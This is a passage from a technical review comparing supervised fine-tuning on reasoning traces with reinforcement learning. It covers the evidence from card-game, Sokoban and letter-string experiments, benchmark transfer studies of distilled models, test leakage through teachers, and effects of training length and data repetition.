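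### One hand under two rules

Suppose the hand is an ace, a 3, a king and a 6. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give a solution under each rule. With the king worth 10,

(10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24

and with the king worth 13,

(6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24

A student that has memorised the king as 10 will repeat the old formula. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but the hand no longer contains a 10, so the checking program rejects the answer. Putting 13 into the old formula also fails, since 13 × 3 − 6 is 33. The student has to read the new value from the prompt and find a different formula.

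Under the old rule, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is also a correct answer for the same hand. If the training set contains only the version with the division sign, SFT makes the model less likely to produce the other version, whereas RL rewards both. Jin and colleagues think this is part of the reason RL helps.

They also tested the model repeatedly during training on the card game. Its score under the changed rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of about 1,100 and then declined, although its accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, the model got worse at reading the new card values but better at finding a formula once it had read them correctly. RL recovered much of the later loss but rarely raised the score above its earlier peak. RL helped only when it started from a checkpoint that already solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule.

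Chu and colleagues' comparison therefore depends partly on when SFT stops. Jin and colleagues used 234 test hands, so a score of 15% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and small differences between the SFT peak and the score after RL may be noise. The evidence for the long decline after the peak is stronger.

### SFT as preparation for RL

Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful, because every run failed when they applied RL directly to the Llama base model. The model wrote long, unstructured responses, in one case a Python program for solving the puzzle, and the checker could not find an answer to reward. RL also failed after too much SFT. When a navigation checkpoint's accuracy under the changed rule had fallen below 1%, RL could not restore it, and the model kept giving compass directions.

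RL's advantage also depended on how many attempts the model had. After a wrong answer, the model received the checker's message and could try again. RL raised the score on the card task under the changed rule by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points when it had one.

The expert answers used for SFT contained no failed attempts, which might have put the model trained on them at a disadvantage. Chu and colleagues therefore also trained a student on sequences that included errors and the checker's messages. Its score under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself, not from the data.

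### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion. They reproduced the failure with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. They trained the students on correct moves named up, down, left and right. When they then renamed the moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the success rate fell to zero.

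To find out why, they built a fake version of the game in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The Qwen student succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 98% in the ordinary game. It could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instructions. Every training prompt had contained the same instructions, so reading them had never made any difference to the loss.

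Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts: they gave the moves random names in each Sokoban example and assigned various values to the face cards. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with reasoning traces. The table shows the Llama student's percentage success rates in the card game. The column for face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 shows results under Chu and colleagues' changed rule.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
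|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one prompt | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 82 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Traces, one prompt | 96 | 93 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| Traces, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT on traces | 92 | 83 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that varied prompts effectively resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts raised the score from 0% to 72% when face cards were worth 7, but only to 6% under the rule Chu and colleagues used. That rule also requires sums with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. Training on traces raised the score more under that rule, even with a single fixed prompt.

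In Sokoban, varied prompts mattered more. When the moves had arbitrary symbols for names, the Qwen student succeeded 22% of the time after training on traces with one prompt, and every time after training on traces with varied prompts. On the hardest puzzles, which had a larger grid and a second box, training on traces with varied prompts scored 40%, compared with 19% for answers with one prompt and 10% for RL.

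Lin and colleagues first trained the teacher, Qwen3-8B, by RL on each task, then trained the student on only the teacher's correct solutions. This is trace distillation, so the result is direct evidence that a student trained on traces can handle changed rules and somewhat harder problems.

The comparison with RL is less secure. In Sokoban, the RL-trained Llama model solved only 43% of puzzles even under the training conditions, so that run clearly went badly. RL also did best with five cards, at least for Llama. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across the tests, including the changed ones. A developer who can't test on the future task couldn't choose a checkpoint that way, and Jin and colleagues' results show how much the choice can matter.

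### Longer tasks

Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MEM1*, changed the length of the task instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer several questions together by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the model rewrites its notes and loses the earlier text, so the notes must contain any information needed later. The RL model was trained on two questions at a time, and the SFT model on one, two and three. The table gives the average number of exactly correct answers.

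| Questions at once | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

With six questions, the RL model got 27% of its answers right and the SFT model got 1.5%. The scoring probably exaggerates the SFT model's collapse, because a response with the wrong number of answers scores zero, even if it answers three of the six questions correctly and then stops. Zhou and colleagues also allowed 6 turns for up to four questions and 20 turns for more, and the prompt shows how many turns remain. The SFT model's collapse coincided with this change in the turn limit. The RL model nevertheless handled both the extra questions and the new limit after training on tasks with only two questions, which is a considerable advantage.

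GPT-4o wrote the SFT data, and it may not have been a good teacher for working while discarding earlier text. On an online shopping task in the same study, it scored 13.8 when it had to work this way, compared with 70.9 for a model that Zhou and colleagues had trained by RL for shopping. The SFT student was also behind when given a single question, so part of its deficit on longer tasks may reflect weaker skill overall.

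Logic puzzles provide a comparison closer to trace distillation. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures the longest stretch of sustained work in each solved trace. When the grid in the puzzle Bridges grew from 7×7 to 8×8, that stretch lengthened by 0.96 steps in a student trained on a teacher's traces, and by 6.63 steps after further training with RL. In another puzzle the increases were closer, at 4.75 and 7.47. The RL stage used harder puzzles than the SFT stage, which may account for some of the difference. RL training has also carried over to longer problems in other tasks, including the arithmetic game Countdown, according to *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025).

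### Models that know only letters

All of these students had been pretrained, which may have taught them parts of the tasks. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by training models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a given order, and the trace shows the string after the first.

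Zhao and colleagues' models got everything right on combinations from the training set. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth. The models always produced the correct intermediate string, but they gave the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. For example, one test moved a letter twice, but in training a first move had always been followed by a replacement. The models tended to apply the most similar combination they had seen. This fits Wang and colleagues' theory that SFT teaches models which steps occur together but not that the steps can be recombined.

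The opposite failure occurred when models trained on the two operations in only one order were tested on the reverse order. They got every final answer right but every trace wrong. The order doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so a model could follow the old procedure and still answer correctly. A verifier that checks only answers would have passed all of these traces.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Inserting a stray token into the question also lowered accuracy, especially when the token appeared among the letters or the names of the operations.

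Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem in which the test loss is at most the training loss, plus a small sampling term, plus

2B × TV

B is the largest possible loss. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of problems. If no test problem could have appeared in training, TV is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem neither rules out failure on new problems nor predicts it.

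It is also questionable whether the results apply to large language models. Training on three combinations does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining operations, much as training on one fixed prompt did nothing to make Lin and colleagues' students use the instructions. Adding examples of the new combination equal to about 0.015% of the data was also enough for the models to learn it, which suggests that they already had most of the skill.

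Model size is a further problem. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) defends small models as a way to run many controlled experiments, but notes that they are orders of magnitude below the scale needed for reasoning in natural language. To address this objection, Zhao and colleagues tested larger models. They found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and similar trends after fine-tuning pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on the letter tasks. These results are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow skills even in a large model, but much weaker evidence about a student model like DeepSeek's, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of varied problems in a language it had already learned.

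### From games to trace distillation

These tasks cover two of the four meanings of generalisation: changed rules and harder problems. Except for the search task, they put nearly everything the student needs in the prompt. They can't show what happens when a teacher relies on facts the student has never learned, as in Ortega and colleagues' example of the boxes. They also can't show whether a student trained on algebra improves at law. Comparisons that use equal computing don't necessarily use equal data. In mathematics, Hou and colleagues found that SFT transferred about as well as RL once both had used the same number of rollouts.

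Chu and colleagues' result bears only indirectly on trace distillation, because their SFT students copied expert answers. The main SFT examples for the card game list the cards, their values and a finished formula, without any of the steps used to find it. The navigation examples similarly give an observation, the current instruction and the correct action. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that these students had no long reasoning traces to learn from.

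## Tests of released distilled models

The distilled models that people use learned from long reasoning traces. DeepSeek and others have released many of them, so outside researchers can test them on material that the developers did not choose. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models, some trained by SFT and others by RL, to see whether models that improve at mathematics also improve in other areas.

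The tests used twelve benchmarks in three groups. The mathematics group consists of two years of AIME problems, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The other-reasoning group covers science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exams (HeadQA). The non-reasoning group covers answering questions about a passage (CoQA), using common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval).

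### The transferability index

For each benchmark, Huan and colleagues compute a model's relative gain over its starting model, (after − before) / before. They average these gains within each group, and then divide by the average for mathematics:

TI(group) = 100 × average gain(group) / average gain(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that the group's relative improvement was half that of mathematics. A negative index means that the group got worse while mathematics improved.

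The table shows this calculation for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and for SimpleRL-7B, a Qwen model of the same size trained by RL. Each cell lists the percentage scores before and after training, then the relative gain.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's 7B student (SFT) | SimpleRL-7B (RL) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.9 → 57.3 (+544%) | 3.3 → 15.7 (+376%) |
| AIME 2025 | 6.8 → 40.0 (+488%) | 1.6 → 7.6 (+375%) |
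| MATH-500 | 62.1 → 87.0 (+40%) | 59.1 → 69.8 (+18%) |
| OlympiadBench | 21.6 → 37.2 (+72%) | 11.6 → 24.1 (+108%) |
| **Mathematics, average** | **+286%** | **+219%** |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.8 → 53.0 (+78%) | 37.5 → 29.3 (−22%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 14.7 → 55.3 (+276%) | 7.8 → 14.7 (+88%) |
| ACPBench | 42.7 → 56.4 (+32%) | 26.8 → 35.4 (+32%) |
| HeadQA | 27.9 → 26.8 (−4%) | 38.4 → 34.1 (−11%) |
| **Other reasoning, average** | **+96%, index 33.4** | **+22%, index 10.0** |
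| CoQA | 0.6 → 0.7 (+17%) | 0.9 → 1.2 (+33%) |
| MC-TACO | 46.6 → 33.9 (−27%) | 61.7 → 59.7 (−3%) |
| IFEval | 32.2 → 46.3 (+44%) | 47.4 → 48.4 (+2%) |
| HaluEval | 5.1 → 1.6 (−69%) | 17.2 → 28.9 (+68%) |
| **Non-reasoning, average** | **−9%, index −3.1** | **+25%, index 11.4** |

Relative gains exaggerate changes in low scores. DeepSeek's student gained 14 points on IFEval and lost 3.5 on HaluEval, but the loss is larger in relative terms because the HaluEval score started at only 5.1%. SimpleRL-7B's 0.3-point gain on CoQA accounts for a third of its positive result on the non-reasoning tests.

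The index also becomes extreme when a model gains little in mathematics. S1.1-7B and OpenThinker2-7B are both SFT students built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Student | Mathematics, average | Non-reasoning, average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | +33% | −55% | −166 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | +183% | −63% | −35 |

The raw scores are safer evidence than the index. OpenThinker2-7B lost more than S1.1-7B on the non-reasoning tests, yet its index is nearly five times closer to zero. If S1.1-7B had gained only 3% in mathematics, the same losses would have given it an index of about −1,800. If its mathematics score had fallen slightly, the index would have been positive, making a model that got worse at everything appear to transfer well.

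### Gains in other kinds of reasoning

Huan and colleagues give indices for nine SFT models, and eight have a positive index for other reasoning. This counts against the claim that students improve only on what they trained on. But part of the gain for DeepSeek's students is not transfer, because a quarter of their training examples were code, which made LiveCodeBench in-domain. Without that benchmark, the 7B student's index for other reasoning falls from 33 to 12, and SimpleRL-7B's falls from 10 to about zero.

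LIMO-32B is a clearer test of generalisation because its developers trained it only on mathematics. It scored higher than its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on GPQA Diamond (62.3% against 40.4%), LiveCodeBench (58.7% against 49.0%) and ACPBench (77.9% against 72.1%). The GPQA gain may be inflated because some of the starting models probably failed to give their answers in a readable form. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23.4% on GPQA, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gains in programming (LiveCodeBench) and planning (ACPBench) are stronger evidence of generalisation.

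Scores on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exams, instead fell in eight of the nine SFT models, by between 1 and 12 points, and rose in four of the six RL models. HeadQA depends heavily on recalled facts, and Ortega and colleagues' analysis of imitation would predict trouble on such tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek's 32B student on three tests of recall, one of them about medical concepts. The student did worse than a reasoning model from the same family in every case, and worse than the family's base or Instruct model in several. It often wrote "Wait" as if to reconsider and then kept its first guess.

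### Starting models and answer formats

On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models have a negative index, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. Huan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than a model's size or family. The survey alone can't support that conclusion, because seven of the nine SFT models started from Instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions, while all the RL models started from base models.

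The models therefore started from different scores. OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on IFEval, whereas SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The finished models follow instructions about equally well, but under the index the first is a case of forgetting and the second a case of transfer. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only RL model with a negative index, also had the highest starting scores of the RL models. It fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval. LIMO-32B, an SFT student of the same size, lost only 3 points on IFEval and 6 on HaluEval.

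Two versions of General-Reasoner both began from Qwen3-14B-Base, so the starting model can't explain why the SFT version fell from 69.2% to 31.7% on IFEval while the RL version rose to 72.0%. The form of the answers could account for much of that difference. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and Huan and colleagues tested it both ways.

| Qwen3-14B | CoQA | MC-TACO | IFEval | HaluEval | HeadQA |
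|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trace | 44.1 | 74.9 | 90.5 | 70.7 | 36.3 |
| With a trace | 2.6 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 5.5 | 35.2 |

Both rows use the same parameters, so forgetting can't explain the difference between them. The model scored 48 points lower on IFEval when it wrote a trace, a larger drop than that of the SFT version of General-Reasoner. IFEval includes rules such as a word limit, which a trace breaks if the scoring program reads it as part of the answer. HaluEval offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and OpenThinker2-7B must have scored 0.1% mostly because it failed to answer in the expected form. The HeadQA score barely changed, so the decline in healthcare exams is less likely to be an artefact of how answers are formatted and scored.

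*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tested two of DeepSeek's students on judging which words are similar in meaning, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The 1.5B student gave no valid answer in 22% of cases and the 7B student in 7%, apparently because they got stuck in reasoning loops. Such failures still matter to a user, who gets no valid answer whether the model is looping or has lost knowledge, but the two problems need different remedies.

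A test of a released model can therefore show whether that model is good at something, which is what anyone deciding whether to download it needs to know. It can't show whether SFT or RL is responsible, because released models also differ in their data and in how long their developers trained them. Isolating the effect of the training method requires training copies of one model on the same questions, some with SFT and others with RL. Huan and colleagues went on to run such an experiment.

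### Teacher, student and starting model together

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, gave six reasoning tasks from psychology to the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, to its six students and to an Instruct model matching each student. Only the 70B student was trained from its matching Instruct model, so for the other five, the difference between the student and the Instruct model combines the effects of distillation and ordinary instruction training. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three tasks with the most room for improvement.

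| Task | Six Instruct models | Six students | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 83.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
| Relations (if A > B and B > C …) | 78.7 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Everyday cause and effect | 64.8 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 81.9 | 85.4 |

The students closed most of the gap to their teacher in syllogisms and about half of it in relations, but only a tenth in everyday cause and effect. Syllogisms and relations follow fixed rules, as mathematics does, while cause and effect depends on knowing how the world usually works. The 70B student did better on that task, closing half the gap, but its gain of 3.5 points on 144 questions could be chance.

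Hu and colleagues themselves draw a harsher conclusion, based on reasoning effort instead of accuracy. They measured how closely the length of a model's reasoning follows the time people need for the same problem. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.53 for the Instruct models and 0.34 for the students. They argue that the students copied their teacher's long-windedness without learning which problems need long thought. They may be right, and the extra length would be expensive for anyone paying by the token. They call this negative transfer, but the students' average accuracy was higher than the Instruct models' on all six tasks.

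*ReJump* (2025) offers a possible explanation of how a student can think less efficiently and still do better. It compares teachers, students and starting models on MATH-500 and on the Game of 24, which is like Chu and colleagues' card game. The students' individual solution attempts succeeded less often than the starting models', but the students reached the right final answer more often because they tried more solutions and more varied ones. A student that works this way needs an output limit long enough for several attempts.

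### Altered and unfamiliar problems

The appendix of *OpenThoughts* (2025), an open project that publishes reasoning data and students trained on it, describes a test of changed wording that uses short puzzles about a girl called Alice. The versions of each puzzle differ in details but need exactly the same reasoning. Distilled students did much better than standard language models, but their scores varied strongly from one version to another. A student that had learned the procedure would have scored about the same on all of them. Standard models' scores also vary across versions, so distillation may not have caused this variation, only failed to remove it.

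*Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that distillation amplifies such weaknesses. Its example is a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 but fails when asked which number leaves 3 when 2 is taken away. On a test set altered in similar ways, smaller distilled models fell further behind Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro than on the original questions. However, Gemini also helped to write the altered questions, which could have favoured it. Comparing a student with its teacher also can't show amplification by itself, because a small model might have had the same difficulty before distillation.

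DeepSeek's distilled models had their worst result on an unusual formal task. In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models*, Koh, Noller and colleagues (2025) asked models which inputs make a program do the most work. For example, one version of the sorting program QuickSort, given three inputs, does the most work when they are already in order, and the model has to write that condition as a logical formula. The prompt gives the formulas for several small input sizes, and the model must extend the pattern to a larger one. A solver checks whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the correct one.

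On 671 such questions from 20 programs, DeepSeek's 32B student scored 50.8% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 69.9%. Every Qwen student scored lower than the Instruct model of its size. One would have expected distillation to help, because the task resembles both mathematics and programming. The token limit may explain part of the deficit. Koh and colleagues warn that long reasoning can use up the space a model needs for its formula. This would most affect a student that reasons at length about every problem. The students were not trained from the Instruct models, so the result shows that the students are a poor choice for this task, but not that distillation made them worse at it.

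### Instructions and other languages

Students can keep their earlier abilities. In *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 72.3% after reasoning training that included examples of following instructions. OpenThinker2-7B, built on the same model, lost 32 points on IFEval in Huan and colleagues' tests. The two studies score IFEval differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The model in *Beyond the Trade-off* lost more on FollowBench, a harder test of following instructions, falling from 55.1% to 49.4%.

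A student can even avoid its teacher's weaknesses. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes students built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained on a small number of long reasoning traces, some of them from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. QwQ scored only 42.5% on IFEval and 19.1% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, but the students kept most of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ability on both. The small amount of training data is probably part of the reason, since one set had only about 17,000 examples, drawn from DeepSeek-R1.

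### Test problems that leak through the teacher

A distilled model can score well on a public benchmark because of leaked test questions rather than transfer. Even if the developer removes every test question from its training set, the teacher may reintroduce some. A teacher that was trained on the benchmark may reproduce its questions when prompted to write new exercises, or output a memorised solution to a close variant. Comparing the distilled model with the starting model does not correct for this, because the leaked problems enter during distillation and so count as part of the gain.

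Benchmarks that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen would avoid the problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used both private benchmarks of this kind and public ones to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does the same for a model from another Chinese company. Neither test settles anything about distillation, because both models' training histories are undocumented. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse both companies of distilling American models and that China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless.

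Contests held after a model's release provide a simpler check for leakage. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, and the 2025 AIME took place that February, so its problems can't have been in their training data. The 7B student scored 40.0% on it, compared with 6.8% for its starting model, so most of its gain in mathematics must be real. Its score was 17 points lower than on the 2024 contest, but this may be because the 2025 problems were harder, rather than because the 2024 problems had leaked into its training data. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which learned by RL without a teacher's traces, dropped by 22 points between the same two contests.

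The student's gains outside mathematics have not been checked for leakage in this way. GPQA Diamond, which dates from 2023, and the problems in the version of LiveCodeBench that Huan and colleagues used all predate DeepSeek's students, so leakage could have raised the scores on either benchmark.

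## Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

Three groups have trained copies of one base model on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects to isolate the effect of the training. Their results seem to conflict. Huan and colleagues found that training on traces damaged most abilities outside mathematics. A later group found broad gains with nearly the same training method, and Hou and colleagues found that the result depended on how many solutions the student model was trained on.

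### SFT and RL from one starting model

Huan and colleagues began with Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the traces, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. They trained one copy of the base model on these traces, a second on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode switched off, and a third by RL on the same problems. The table gives scores in percent.

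| Test | Base model | SFT with traces | SFT without traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
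| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved all twelve scores. Training on traces improved five and lowered seven, including programming (LiveCodeBench) and all four non-reasoning tests. The two models scored similarly on AIME and MATH-500, so a difference in mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the gap on the other tests.

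Some of the scores probably reflect how the tests were run. The student trained on traces gained 39 points on AIME 2024 and 25 on MATH-500, but lost 3 on OlympiadBench, which is also competition mathematics. Huan and colleagues ran AIME and MATH-500 with one evaluation program and chose tokens with some randomness. They ran OlympiadBench with another program and always chose the most likely token, which can easily cause models that reason at length to get stuck repeating themselves. The student's score fell on five of the six tests run with the second program. The exception was ACPBench, where all three trained copies gained more than 54 points. The base model had probably failed to give readable answers on that test, so these gains are weak evidence of better planning.

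The comparison also gave RL far more text to learn from. Both methods went through the questions about one and a half times. Each time, the SFT student trained on one trace per question, while the RL model generated 16 attempts. RL therefore used about 1.1 million attempts, compared with 47,000 traces for SFT.

### How far each method moves the model

Huan and colleagues then looked inside the models for a reason. As a network reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers reduced these lists to positions on two axes, chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible, and averaged the positions over all layers to get a single point z. The drift caused by training is the distance

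d = ‖ z(after) − z(before) ‖

The table sets the drift on each group of tests beside the average score on the non-reasoning tests.

| Model | Drift, mathematics | Drift, other reasoning | Drift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

The model drifted least under RL in every group, and Huan and colleagues conclude that this stability is why RL generalises. Their non-reasoning results don't fit that explanation well. The student trained on traces drifted only slightly more than the RL model but scored 32 points lower. The student trained without traces drifted three times as far but scored higher than the one trained with them.

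They also measured changes in the models' output. On IFEval, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model was 0.283 for the SFT student trained without traces and 0.019 for the RL model. They then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in responses written by the trained models. The average token was 10.6 places lower in the base model's ranking for the same SFT student and 0.98 places lower for the RL model. The RL model would be expected to change less, because RL trains a model on text it wrote itself. A student that has learned to begin every answer with a few words of deliberation will also show a large change on these measures, even if it has lost no ability.

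One example shows how the new habit can do harm. Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email and told the models to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else. The RL model did so. The SFT student broke this rule by thinking aloud first, then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

### Scores that fall and then recover

Ren and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that students like this one had not trained for long enough. Their experiment used the same base model and teacher, with 20,480 mathematics problems and one verified trace for each. One pass through the data took 80 updates (adjustments of the model's parameters).

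After one pass, the student's results were similar to the earlier ones. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but it gained only 3 points on GPQA Diamond and 5 on LiveCodeBench, and lost 10 on IFEval. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) one-fifth as large, its LiveCodeBench score also fell, and it lost 24 points on IFEval.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model for eight passes, testing it as they went. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over three runs.

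| Updates | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 42.1 | 59.4 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
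| 640 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

The training data contained no science or programming. In the run that Ren and colleagues use for their main comparisons, the student scored 63.3% on GPQA Diamond and 55.1% on LiveCodeBench. They report the base model's GPQA score as 44.1% in those comparisons and 41.8% elsewhere, so the student gained between 19 and 22 points on GPQA.

The last column of the table suggests that the scores fell at first because the student learned to write at length before it learned to use that length to solve problems. Between the 10th and 20th updates, its GPQA responses became about 18 times longer. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens and averaged 23,300, so many must have reached the limit before giving an answer.

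Ren and colleagues compared how the student handled one geometry problem early and late in training. After 40 updates, it derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it reached the token limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic slip, solved the problem again by another method, found that the results disagreed, and corrected the slip. Ren and colleagues also counted words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" and "actually", in the GPQA responses. After 40 updates, wrong responses had 26 of these words per 1,000 tokens and correct responses had 15. After 640 updates, both had about 10 or fewer.

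Training for too long can also lower scores, but this happened only with a fairly extreme schedule. Scores held steady or kept rising over 16 passes through the data when the learning rate gradually decreased, as it had in the main runs. When the learning rate was twice as high and stayed constant, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

Other starting models also improved, but not all of them kept their earlier abilities. IBM's base model Granite-4.1-8B rose from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA Diamond and from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. InternLM2.5-20B doubled its GPQA score and lost 4 points on IFEval. The evidence for transfer to science and programming is therefore broader than the evidence that students still follow instructions as well as before.

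### Repeating traces or adding new ones

Eight passes mean more updates as well as more repetition. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues trained one student for eight passes over about 2,500 traces and another for one pass over all 20,480. Both students had 640 updates of 32 traces each. The third row of the table shows the student from the main experiment, which also had 640 updates but used 256 traces in each.

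| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 traces, once | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 traces, eight times | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 traces, eight times | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

The student trained on an eighth of the problems did better, scoring 13 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Ren and colleagues attribute the further lead of the student in the last row to its more varied data. They may be right, but that student also processed eight times as many traces in total as either of the others.

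Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same thing with even smaller sets. Their data mixed mathematics with programming, instruction following and conversation, and each run consisted of 51,200 single-trace updates. The 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 scored 17.7% on AIME 2024 after training once on 51,200 traces, and 42.3% after training 16 times on 3,200 traces. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the larger set.

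Repetition stopped helping at about the point where the student had memorised the traces. Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often the student's most likely next token matched the training text. For Olmo, this rose from 76% after one pass to 98% after 16 and 100% after 32, while its average test score rose from 17% to about 39% and then levelled off. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored best after 8 passes, at 29%, and had fallen to 12% after 128. A developer can therefore use this measure to decide when to stop training, without test questions.

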